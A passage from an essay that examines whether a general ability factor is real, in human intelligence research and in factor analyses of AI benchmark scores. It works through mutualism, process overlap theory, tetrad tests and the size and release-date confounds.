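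dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other abilities. The first term describes ordinary growth, which starts at speed aᵢ and levels off at a limit, Kᵢ, set by the person's resources for that ability. The second term adds the help from the other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i.

Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

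xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

So each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from every other ability.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew each person's 16 limits independently, so a person's limit for memory was unrelated to their limit for language. When all the M values were zero, meaning that the abilities did not interact, the final abilities did not correlate. When all the M values were 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a one-factor model fitted the data well. These results looked very similar to those of a third simulation, in which the abilities did not interact but a common factor linked their limits.

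In the equation, such a small M has a large effect because each ability receives a little from every other ability. With 16 abilities and M = 0.05, raising one person's limit for memory by 1 point raises their final memory by about 1.14 points and each of the other 15 abilities by about 0.19. Adding up the contributions from all 16 abilities gives an expected correlation of 0.51.

In this model, people can get the same high average for different reasons. One may have exceptionally high limits for memory, another for language, and a third may have no low limits anywhere. No single quantity is high in all three. When the researchers drew the M values at random, so that some abilities hindered others, the correlations varied more but remained mostly positive.

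The simulation shows only that mutualism could produce the observed pattern. Skills might support each other in a similar way while a language model trains, for example if practice in coding improves mathematics. This is an inference, because van der Maas and colleagues modelled human development.

### A bottleneck shared by many tests

According to *process overlap theory*, which Kovacs and Conway proposed in 2016, a vocabulary question requires verbal processes and a mental-rotation question requires spatial ones, but both also require *executive processes*, such as keeping the goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Many kinds of test require executive processes, so these overlap with the specialised processes more than the specialised processes overlap with each other.

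The theory also says that strength in one domain can't make up for failure in another. Within a domain, such as the verbal one, the processes add up. Across domains, their probabilities multiply:

P(correct) = P(executive demands met) × P(specific demands met)

Suppose Anna meets the executive demands of a question 50 percent of the time and its verbal or spatial demands 90 percent of the time. She answers 45 percent of the questions correctly on both the vocabulary test and the mental rotation test. Ben meets the executive demands 95 percent of the time and the verbal or spatial demands 70 percent of the time, so he answers 66.5 percent correctly on both. Ben scores higher than Anna on both tests although he is worse at both verbal and spatial processing.

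Kovacs and Conway write about people, but an AI model that keeps losing track of its instructions might similarly do badly on tests of chemistry and coding, whatever it knows about either. They also expect tests to correlate more strongly in populations with weaker executive processes, where failures of those processes cause more of the errors. If so, the size of a general factor depends partly on who took the tests.

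Kovacs and Conway treat specific abilities, such as verbal ability, as reflective constructs. They treat *g* as formative, a consequence of the correlations among those abilities, and compare it to socioeconomic status. Kovacs and Conway (2019) draw the practical conclusion that an IQ score is an index of specific abilities.

It is unclear how much process overlap theory differs from Spearman's theory. If a single executive process limited performance on every test, that process would itself be a general cause. A 2016 reply, *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies*, argues that the theory strengthens *g* theory instead of opposing it. The disagreement seems to depend on whether there are several separate executive processes. Kovacs and Conway cite a review which found that very simple cognitive tasks do not correlate with one another, though each correlates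 with *g*. This finding favours several sources over one, but it comes from experiments on tasks, and no one could have inferred it from the general factor.

### The case for a real general ability

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises several kinds of evidence that defenders of a causal *g* cite, before applying the debate to AI. Researchers have found positive correlations between test scores in many populations and with many sets of tests. General factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlate with each other above 0.95. *g* also predicts educational attainment, job performance and health.

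This is good evidence that *g* is stable and useful, but a summary of many separate things can also be stable and useful. Under sampling theory, two large sets of tests would draw on much the same bonds, so their general factors should agree closely. An index can also predict job performance without causing anything, if some of its components matter for the job.

The defenders have stronger arguments against particular alternatives. Van der Maas and colleagues report three objections to sampling theory from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests load highly on *g*, though they should draw on few bonds. Some tests that seem unrelated, such as scanning a picture and scanning one's memory, correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, though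 the loss of shared bonds should cause general ones.

Kovacs and Conway cite brain damage as evidence against *g*. Damage in one place can impair spatial ability and spare verbal ability, and damage elsewhere can do the reverse. They argue that if a patient used one general ability for both, damage to it couldn't impair only one of them. A *g* theorist can reply that the damage affected specific abilities below *g*, but Kovacs and Conway find this reply less convincing for brain damage than for other evidence.

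Jensen's own version of *g* avoids most of the problem. He held that *g* could be a property that affects every mental process, such as the speed of mental operations, and denied that it is a process itself. Similarly, a computer's clock speed affects all its programs, and deleting one program doesn't slow the others. This may be the most defensible form of the hypothesis, but the search for such a property has had limited success. According to Kovacs and Conway, the integrity of the brain's white-matter tracts is a promising candidate and accounts for about 10 percent of the variance in the general factor.

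So a causal *g* remains a reasonable hypothesis about people, but the correlations can't establish it, because each rival explanation predicts them too.

### Four inputs and one training budget

For AI models there is a simpler alternative than any of these. Larger developers spend more on everything. Let *training scale* stand for the amount of computation and data that goes into a model, and suppose that four inputs to some dangerous capability each correlate with it at 0.9. Call them knowledge, planning, tool use and persistence. Apart from scale, nothing connects them. With standardised scores, each input is

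yᵢ = 0.9s + uᵢ

where s is training scale and the uᵢ are unrelated to s and to one another. Every pair of inputs then correlates at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

In a principal component analysis of these four scores, the first component has a variance of 1 + 3 × 0.81 = 3.43 out of a total of 4, or 86 percent. The other three each have a variance of 0.19, or about 5 percent. A one-factor model fits perfectly, with a loading of 0.9 for every input, and the factor accounts for 81 percent of the variance.

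But the factor is scale. No input causes another, and none of the AI models contains an ability that it uses for all four. An analyst who didn't know how the data was generated might well name the factor "general capability" and rank the models by it.

Scale is a common cause of the scores, but this makes the reflective equation true only if the construct is scale rather than an ability. The amount of computation a developer used is a fact about the model's history, just as a school's budget is a fact about the school. Developers usually know it without testing the model, and it can't change once training has ended, whereas an ability could improve with later fine-tuning.

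An analyst who knows the scale of each model can remove its influence with the formula for a partial correlation:

(r₁₂ − r₁ₛr₂ₛ) / √((1 − r₁ₛ²)(1 − r₂ₛ²)) = (0.81 − 0.81) / 0.19 = 0

Among AI models of the same scale, therefore, a good score on planning tells the analyst nothing about tool use.

Spearman applied this kind of correction in 1904. He regarded children's ages as irrelevant to native ability, so he removed their influence from the school rankings. In one school this raised the correlation between cleverness and pitch discrimination from 0.45 to 0.69. Age had masked part of the relationship in Spearman's data, whereas scale creates all of it in the example. In both cases, the analyst has to decide which common influences to remove before interpreting what remains.

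Real AI models are unlikely to be this simple. Krakauer lists several reasons why their scores might rise together without a shared mechanism: later models are better at nearly everything, developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, and laboratories optimise their models for known benchmarks. The next section covers statistical studies of how much of the variance in actual benchmark data a general factor accounts for. Even a share of 86 percent would not show what the factor is, as the scale example illustrates.

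### The tetrad test

Researchers can sometimes rule out a single factor. *Bootstrapping a Test Statistic for Vanishing Tetrads* (Bollen and Ting, 1998) defines a *tetrad* as the difference between two products of covariances among four variables. A tetrad *vanishes* when the two products are equal.

If four tests depend on one factor and have unrelated errors, all their tetrads vanish. Each correlation is then a product of two loadings, so r₁₂ × r₃₄ equals λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄, and so does the product for every other way of splitting the four tests into two pairs. With loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6:

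r₁₂ × r₃₄ = 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024

r₁₃ × r₂₄ = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024

r₁₄ × r₂₃ = 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

Now suppose that tests 1 and 2 cover biology, tests 3 and 4 cover software, the two tests in each subject correlate at 0.7, and every biology test correlates with every software test at 0.4. The first product is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the other two are 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. No set of four loadings can produce these correlations, so one factor isn't enough. Yet all six correlations are positive, and the first principal component still accounts for 62.5 percent of the variance. An analyst who looked only at that percentage could easily miss the two groups.

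Bollen and Ting (2000), in *A Tetrad Test for Causal Indicators*, use tetrads to decide between reflective indicators, which they call effect indicators, and causal, or formative, ones. The reflective model requires some tetrads to be zero that can be nonzero under the formative model. When the reflective model also requires every tetrad that is zero under the formative model to be zero, as it often does, the researcher can test the extra ones. If they clearly differ from zero, the data count against the reflective model.

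Bollen, Lennox and Dahly (2009) observe in *Practical Application of the Vanishing Tetrad Test for Causal Indicator Measurement Models* that researchers have few ways to tell a cause of a construct from an effect of it, which makes the test useful. But it is much better at rejecting one factor than at confirming one ability, because cases with no general ability can pass it, as three examples show. In the scale example, every correlation is 0.81, so every product is 0.6561 and all the tetrads vanish. They also vanish on average under random sampling of bonds, and in the mutualism model with equal M values.

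Even rejecting a single factor requires enough data. Bollen and Ting found that their test statistic departs further from its theoretical distribution as samples get smaller and as the number of tetrads rises. Samples of AI models are often small. With 20 models, the usual 95 percent interval around a correlation of 0.7 runs from about 0.37 to 0.87, and the interval around 0.4 runs from just below zero to 0.72. With so few models, an analyst might fail to separate the biology tests from the software tests, so a failure to reject one factor would be very weak evidence that there is only one.

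### A Rasch model of parole

Item response theory has the same problem, even though it works with individual questions. *Formative and Reflective Models* describes a 1979 study in which Perline, Wainer and Wright fitted a Rasch model to records of 490 people on parole. The nine yes-or-no items included whether the person had a high-school diploma, had two or fewer prior convictions, had no history of using opiates or barbiturates, and planned to live with a spouse or children. The researchers described the latent trait as an ability to complete parole without violations, and reported that the data appeared to fit the model overall.

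Stenner, Burdick and Stone think the items more likely make up a composite. Living with a family may well help someone stay out of trouble, but it is hard to see as the result of an underlying ability to succeed on parole. More generally, they argue that a Rasch model describes associations. It fits when people with more favourable items overall are more likely to have each one. This can happen whether the trait causes the items, the items cause the outcome, or a comfortable upbringing causes most of the items.

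When Perline and his colleagues checked whether the items behaved the same way among people with low and high total scores, they found "serious signs of item instability". A stricter reading of the fit statistics might therefore have made them more cautious. But a better fit would not have settled the direction of cause, just as a one-factor model can fit perfectly when the factor is training scale rather than an ability. The same is true when a researcher fits an item response model to AI benchmarks to get a capability score.

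### Adding a cause from outside the tests

Correlations among test scores are weak evidence of a single ability, partly because they leave out everything that might change the scores. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020) adds another variable, Z. VanderWeele's argument in the previous section concerned outcomes, but it also applies to causes. If Z affects the tests only by changing the latent variable, its effect on each test must be proportional to that test's loading.

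Suppose a developer gives some models extra training on biology texts, and this training is Z. Four tests have the same loadings as before.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Gain if the training raises one ability by 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Gain if it teaches only the subject of test 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, dividing each score's gain by its loading gives 0.5 for all four scores. In the second, it gives 0.5 for one score and zero for the other three, which contradicts the claim that the training worked only through the common factor.

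This version of the test requires at least three indicators, because the researcher has to estimate the loadings. It also depends on the assumptions behind those estimates, such as unrelated errors. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt consider this potentially undesirable, so they offer a second version that doesn't use the loadings. If there is a single factor, the effects of Z on any two tests must keep the same ratio as Z changes. For example, if a small dose of biology training raises test 1 by 0.20 and test 2 by 0.16, a large dose that raises test 1 by 0.50 should raise test 2 by 0.40. A gain of 0.10 on test 2 would be evidence against a single factor. This version needs at least two doses, because some ratio always fits one pair of gains.

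Human intelligence test scores are a rough historical parallel, though Kovacs and Conway do not present them this way. Average scores rose across the twentieth century, by as much as 15 IQ points per generation on tests of abstract reasoning but by only 2 or 3 points in half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic. If a rise in *g* alone had caused both gains, the loading for vocabulary would have to be about a tenth of the loading for abstract reasoning. Vocabulary would then hardly correlate with the other tests, but it does correlate with them. Some *g* theorists accept that the rise was independent of *g*. This keeps their theory consistent with the data, but it means that scores on a test with a substantial loading can climb for a long time without any change in *g*.

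The test result depends heavily on the choice of Z. In the scale example, suppose Z is a model's release year, and later models differ from earlier ones only in scale. Z's effects on the four inputs are then exactly proportional to their loadings, so the data pass the test. If Z were training on biology texts, the data would fail. Release dates and training budgets are among the easiest facts to collect about an AI model, but they are the least likely to reveal that a factor is really scale. Experiments that change one component directly are better tests.

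### Differences between models and structure inside one

All the correlations in this section describe differences between members of a group. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have cognitive abilities and limitations but would not have *g*, because there would be nobody left to differ from. They also give the example of a man called John, who did better than most people on vocabulary questions. Correlations support the prediction that he will probably do better than most on mental rotation too, but not the claim that he used his general intelligence to answer both kinds of question.

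Jensen, on the other side of the dispute, made much the same distinction. He wrote that a researcher could discover a mental process by observing one person, but could discover a factor only by observing several. In their 2017 paper on network models, van der Maas and colleagues describe this as a lasting division in psychology between research on general mechanisms and research on individual differences.

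Cars are an easier case because we know how they work. Cars that accelerate quickly also tend to have quiet cabins, because expensive cars tend to have both features. No single part produces both, and tuning the engine will not make the cabin quieter. Every car also needs a battery to start the engine and the air conditioning, but if all the batteries work equally well, they contribute nothing to the correlations. Comparing systems can therefore fail to reveal a component that is essential to everything they do.

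This complicates Krakauer's way of applying the dispute to AI. He suggests that a general factor would be closer to a real mechanism if it reflected something the models share, such as the transformer architecture (the design behind most current language models) or the objective of predicting text, and closer to a mere statistical regularity if it reflected common training data or the tendency of later models to be better. But anything that all the models share equally can't explain why some score higher than others. A shared architecture or shared data could produce the correlations only if it worked better in some models than in others. His distinction is sensible, but a researcher would have to look inside individual models, or alter them, to draw it.

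The two kinds of claim support different uses of the same number. In the scale example, an evaluator can reasonably expect a model from the same population that scores one standard deviation above average on planning to score about 0.81 standard deviations above average on tool use, even before testing it on tool use. If the developer of an average model raises its planning score by one standard deviation with extra planning exercises, the same calculation predicts a gain of 0.81 standard deviations in tool use, but the actual gain is zero.

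## Statistical studies across many AI models

Since 2023, researchers have run factor analyses on AI benchmark scores. Almost every study finds positive correlations between the tests and one factor much larger than the rest. The studies disagree on how many smaller factors there are, and on how much of the large factor just reflects differences in model size and age.

### Two early studies

Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of tests, and settled on three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension accounted for 33 percent of the shared variance, more than either of the other factors. It correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count, the number of adjustable values in its neural network and the usual measure of its size. Ryan Kearns reviews this study in *Quantifying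 construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis released in February 2026.

The three-factor model fitted badly. Its comparative fit index was 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the conventional minimum of 0.90. Twenty-nine AI models are also very few for estimating the 351 correlations among 27 tasks.

Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a larger sample of 591 models, left after removing redundant ones from 3,862 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models. Scores on 12 tests fitted a general factor plus one narrower factor for reading, writing and subject knowledge. Grouping the tests under abilities borrowed from research on human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, did not fit acceptably. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance in the scores.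 Model size explained about 25 percent of the differences between models on the general factor.

According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac interpreted the general factor as achievement. It resembled crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge and skills), and they found little evidence of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). Their interpretation seems sensible, since most of their tests came from the MMLU exam, and a model trained on a great deal of text should do well on exams in many subjects.

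### How large the general factor is

Kearns used the same leaderboard but kept 4,395 models and analyzed their scores on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles on topics such as dates, sarcasm and the positions of shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Correlations ranged from 0.11 for a pair of dissimilar tasks to 0.93 for two tasks that both involve recalling attributes from a list. He extracted five factors, and the first accounted for 72 percent of the shared variance.

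*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. It found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the total variance, and that every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. The data came from Artificial Analysis, which runs all its benchmarks on every provider's models in the same way.

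Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, also used the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other. His copy, from 6 July 2026, lists 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks he used. He calls four of the twelve "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require software tools.

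| Study | AI models | Tests | Largest factor or component | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of shared variance | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% of total variance | 2 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance | 5 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of total variance | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variance | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% of shared variance | 1 |

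The percentages in the table aren't directly comparable. Zhu extracted three factors, whose squared loadings add up to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, and the 74.5 percent figure is the first factor's share of the variance explained by all three. The twelve standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 12, so the same factor accounts for only 65 percent of the total variance, almost exactly what Ilić and Gignac found. The first principal component of Zhu's data accounts for 79.4 percent of the total variance. If Zhu had extracted only one factor, its share of the explained variance would have been 100 percent by definition.

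The share also depends heavily on seemingly minor choices. When Zhu kept one row per underlying model, leaving 89 rows, the share rose from 74.5 to 90.2 percent. Using ranks instead of scores gave 94.5 percent. The first factor remains large under all of these choices, but a ten-point difference between two studies means little.

### How researchers count factors

The usual methods for deciding which principal components to keep use *eigenvalues*. An eigenvalue is the variance of a component when every test has a variance of 1, so a component with an eigenvalue below 1 accounts for less variance than a single test. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. *Parallel analysis* is stricter in small samples. The analyst generates random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds nearly all those from the random scores.

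In Zhu's data, the first two eigenvalues are 9.53 and 0.91. Only the first exceeds 1, the cutoff in Kaiser's rule, and only the first exceeds the 95th percentile for random scores (1.79 for the first eigenvalue and 1.57 for the second), so both rules keep one factor. A criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters selects four. Zhu also cites Maimon and colleagues (2026), who found eight factors in data from 60 models and 44 benchmarks using Kaiser's rule and a cumulative-variance threshold.

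The number of models also affects how many factors a study can detect. In one of Krakauer's analyses, with six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue is 1.49, which would count as a factor under Kaiser's rule. But he had only nine models with complete scores, and when he shuffled the scores at random, the second eigenvalue was above 1.49 in 65 percent of the shuffles. With several thousand models, random scores would almost never produce a second eigenvalue that large, so 1.49 would count as a factor. A study of a few dozen models may therefore find one factor only because its sample was too small to reveal a second. This is less of a concern for Zhu's study, where the second eigenvalue is below 1.

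### Removing size or release date

Training scale can produce a perfect general factor without any shared ability, as the four-input example showed. To find out how much scale contributes in practice, researchers predict each test score from a model's size or release date, subtract the prediction, and analyse what is left.

Kearns predicts each score with an S-shaped scaling law:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−α(log n − β))

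Here n is the parameter count and c is the score expected from guessing, such as 0.25 on questions with four options. β is the log of the size at which models score halfway between guessing and perfect, and α is how steeply scores rise around that size. The curve explained 52 percent of the variance on the best-predicted task and 12 percent on the worst. Subtracting the curve lowered the average correlation among the tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

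Developers of the leading models mostly don't publish parameter counts, so the other two studies use release dates. Krakauer fitted a straight line to 19 models' scores on each of five benchmarks, plotted against release date. Release date explained 47 to 72 percent of the variance in each benchmark's scores. Removing this trend lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance from 90 to 77 percent. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variance in the first factor (R² = 0.505), and removing the trend lowered that factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent.

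In all three datasets, the tests still have a good deal in common after the adjustment, whereas in the four-input example they had nothing left in common. Size and date, as measured in these studies, therefore can't be the whole explanation.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the remainder is an ability, because parameter count and release date are poor measures of training scale. A small model trained on a huge amount of text may have used more computation than a large one. Go back to the four inputs, each correlated with true scale at 0.9 and otherwise unrelated, and suppose the analyst has only a proxy that correlates with true scale at 0.7. Each input then correlates with the proxy at 0.63, and the adjustment leaves a correlation of

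(0.81 − 0.63²) / (1 − 0.63²) = 0.68

between every pair of inputs, although no ability connects them.

Adjusting for release date can also remove too much. If newer models reason better, release date partly reflects that improvement, and subtracting it removes some of the ability being measured. Zhu makes this point about his own analysis. Separating ability from release date would require a comparison that changes training while holding other things fixed, which a leaderboard doesn't contain.

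Zhu wrote down four hypotheses before he looked at the data. According to his own file records, he saved the plan 59 minutes before he captured the leaderboard, though he deposited it publicly only later. In one hypothesis, he predicted that removing the date trend would lower the first factor's share by at least 15 percentage points. The drop was 14.9, and he reports that part of the hypothesis as not met.

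The missing 0.1 of a point probably matters little, because the 95 percent interval around the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. The data are consistent with no drop and with one twice as large as estimated.

Zhu chose the 15-point threshold because he believed that Kearns's correction for scale had cut a dominant factor from 72 to 41 percent, but he later acknowledged that he had misread the thesis. With one row per underlying model, the drop was 24.1 points. Among the 58 models with known training computation, the drop was 16.5 points after removing the effect of date alone, but only 9.3 after removing the effects of both date and computation. Zhu suggests that the two predictors split the variance they share. But removing both must take out at least as much variance as removing one, so it is more likely that this statistic is unstable in small samples.

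### A model in which size informs abilities

Kearns thinks that researchers should build size into the measurement model instead of subtracting it beforehand. His *structured capabilities model* has two steps. A model's size partly determines its abilities, and its abilities determine its test scores, with error at both steps:

ability = w × log n + residual

score = loading × ability + error

The second line is the reflective equation extended to several abilities. The first line adds parameter count as a cause from outside the tests, so together the two lines resemble a MIMIC model.

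Suppose w is 0.4 for some ability, and a task has a loading of 0.8 on that ability. Log n is 2.3 higher for a model with 70 billion parameters than for one with 7 billion, so the larger model's expected ability is 0.92 higher (0.4 × 2.3) and its expected score on the task is 0.74 higher (0.8 × 0.92). Two models with 7 billion parameters can still differ in ability because of the residual.

Kearns also rescales the scores before fitting the model, because a gain near the top of a test is usually harder to achieve than the same gain in the middle. On a multiple-choice test with four options, his formula counts a gain from 85 to 95 percent correct 2.3 times as much as a gain from 60 to 70 percent.

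With raw scores and no term for model size, the first factor accounted for 72 percent of the shared variance. In the full structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns concludes that including size shows that the dominant factor is an illusion, a stand-in for scale.

His own results don't support that explanation. He also fitted a version with the stretched scores and no size term, and its three largest factors had shares of 41, 37 and 14 percent. The dominant factor had therefore broken up without the size term, and adding size changed almost nothing. Stretching the scores seems to have caused the breakup. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to 91.8 percent.

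Part of that conflict may be technical. Analysts can *rotate* a set of factors, or recombine them into new factors that fit the data equally well. Rotation can spread the variance of one dominant factor over several. Zhu measures the dominant factor's share of the variance before rotating. Kearns allows the factors to correlate, so a general ability could be present in those correlations even when no single factor dominates.

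The size term has some support, since it improved both criteria that balance fit against complexity, though the plain measures of fit got slightly worse. To test prediction, Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used the lowest-scoring 80 percent of models to learn how those abilities related to the missing task. He then predicted the scores of the top 20 percent. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone.

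The advantage over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70 percent of it came from a single task about sequences of events. The much larger error when predicting from size alone is more informative, because it shows that scores on other tasks contain information about a model that its parameter count doesn't.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

In April 2026, Krakauer argued that the general factor had peaked and begun to decline. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks, though 58 percent of the cells in his table were empty. He used four benchmarks for the comparison over time, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

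| Period | Models | First component's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers first took the same approach, training larger models on more data, and then began to specialise. The last period includes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which use extra computation to work through a problem before answering. These models improved more at hard mathematics than at recalling facts.

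Four models are too few to establish this idea, though it is plausible. Even with seven models and four tests, the first component accounted for at least 64 percent of the variance in 5 percent of Krakauer's random shuffles, and with four models random scores would reach that share more often. The last row of the table is therefore compatible with one factor, two factors or none. Krakauer acknowledges this and calls the second factor in that period a descriptive observation. When he instead added models one at a time and recalculated, the first component's share fell only from 95.5 to 93.3 percent.

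The fall from 92 to 80 percent is based on 15 models, and saturation could explain some of it. For example, two tests might measure the same ability, each with a random error of 2 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the tests correlate at 100 / (100 + 4) = 0.96. Once most models are near the top and the standard deviation has shrunk to 2 points, the correlation drops to 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.50. An analyst would see the general factor weaken even though the tests still measure one ability.

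As a second kind of evidence for specialisation, Krakauer removed the first component from five benchmarks and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that gains in one skill come at the expense of another. But removing the component would produce an average close to this anyway. The component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to nearly zero, and if one remainder is positive, the others must be negative on balance. With equal variances, the average correlation among five such remainders is −1/4.

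Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated (0.59), as did school arithmetic and programming (0.53). This may reflect a real division between hard reasoning and routine execution, but parallel analysis found no second component in any sample large enough to test.

Zhu's data are more recent and include many reasoning models, and the first component still accounts for 79.4 percent of the variance in twelve benchmarks. This makes a collapse of the general factor less likely, but it doesn't refute Krakauer, because Zhu's sample also includes weak models, whose low scores on everything raise the correlations.

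### Predicting a benchmark from the others

Zhu's other failed hypothesis was that his four economic benchmarks would form their own factor once he had removed the date trend. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, so it found no separate economic one. When he extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded on the same one, at between 0.50 and 1.01. But a test of difficult programming tasks, which he had classified as scientific coding, also loaded on it at 0.82, and a test of broad knowledge at 0.69, so the factor was not specific to economic tasks.

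He then tried to predict models' scores on each economic benchmark from their scores on the other eleven benchmarks, which he summarised in two ways, as a plain average and as scores on three factors. He tested each prediction on models that he had left out when fitting it.

The plain average explained 77.1 percent of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 80.8 percent. Using the factors reduced mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95 percent interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The improvement is probably real but too small for most people to notice. On a benchmark where models have a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error would shrink from about 7.1 points to 6.5.

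Those figures come from ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors did much worse than the average, raising the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. The tree methods were less accurate even with the plain average, and 96 rows is not much data for them, so the linear result deserves more weight. But Zhu had not specified in the plan which method would be decisive, so a sceptic could dispute that weighting.

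The three factors also improved prediction for the eight non-economic benchmarks, by a slightly larger average of 0.048, so what the plain average misses isn't specific to economic work. Because Zhu hid only one benchmark at a time, the prediction for each economic benchmark always used the other three. He notes that hiding all four at once would be a sharper test, and that he didn't run it.

Zhu reads the gain in prediction from using three factor scores instead of a plain average as evidence of structure that one index misses. But some of the gain could come from better weighting of a single ability. A plain average weights every benchmark equally, while three factor scores allow unequal weights. Even if one ability produced all the scores, the best prediction would give more weight to the benchmarks that measure it well. A fairer comparison would be with a single factor with the best weights.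 Zhu did test his first factor alone, and it explained only 11 percent of the variance, probably because rotation had already divided the general variance among the three factors.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

All of these studies need models that took the same tests, which is why Zhu could use only 96 of 548 configurations. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids this by applying item response theory to whole benchmarks. Its formula is the Rasch model's with a slope, α, added for each benchmark. C is an AI model's capability and D is a benchmark's difficulty:

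expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

Ho and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to place 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale, as Zhu notes.

Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a new one has a difficulty of 3, and both have a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 1 should score 73 percent on the old benchmark and 12 percent on the new one. Scores from models tested on both benchmarks show the gap in difficulty. A model that was tested only on the new benchmark and scored 50 percent then gets a capability of 3, and the equation predicts that it would have scored 95 percent on the old one. A chain of such overlaps can connect models released years apart that have no benchmark in common.

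The method assumes a single dimension without testing for one. It treats every departure from the curve as error, including a consistent strength in programming. If a developer publishes mostly programming scores for a model that is unusually good at programming, the index will overstate the model's ability in other areas. Patterns in the errors could reveal further dimensions, for example if one developer's models repeatedly beat their predicted scores on the same kind of test.

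One dimension may be enough to rank models. Zhu built a similar scale for *The Price of Intelligence*, and removing the benchmarks that might have leaked into training data hardly changed the order of the models (the rank correlation was 0.998). Removing them had a much larger effect on the price index he calculated from the scale. A score can therefore rank models reliably without reliably measuring how much more capable one is than another.

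### Related models and missing tests

The sample contains 4,395 models, but many models on a public leaderboard are versions of one another. If they came in families of 20, and models within a family had a correlation of 0.9, the sample would carry about as much information as 243 unrelated models. Families can also create factors. If a popular base model is good at tracking objects, every model built from it inherits that strength, and the analysis counts it again each time. Ilić and Gignac dealt with this most thoroughly, but they discarded 85 percent of their models to do so.

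Shared test formats are another problem. All of Kearns's tasks were multiple choice, and the software graded the answer letter to which a model gave the highest probability. A model that handles lettered options badly would lose points on all 19 tasks, even if it could answer the same questions in another format, and this would look like low general ability.

A general factor also depends on which tests go into it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology: completing visual patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The models' average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, but the picture version of the pattern test correlated with the standard average at only 0.09. With at most ten models, the 95 percent interval around that figure is at least as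 wide as −0.57 to 0.68. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence of a separate ability, though it suggests that a test unlike the others may not follow the general factor.

None of these studies set out to test dangerous capabilities. Kearns states that his tasks do not assess safety. Zhu's battery comes closest because it includes command-line work, a skill an attacker would also need, but its tasks are ordinary technical ones.

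Applying the results to a danger score is therefore an inference. Nobody has yet shown that a test of, say, planning a cyberattack would behave like Zhu's economic benchmarks. If it did, a general index would predict most of the differences between models, with a typical error of about half a standard deviation. An evaluator could use this prediction to decide which models to test first, but an error that size could easily put a model near a danger threshold on the wrong side of it.

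## Experiments that change one component of a model

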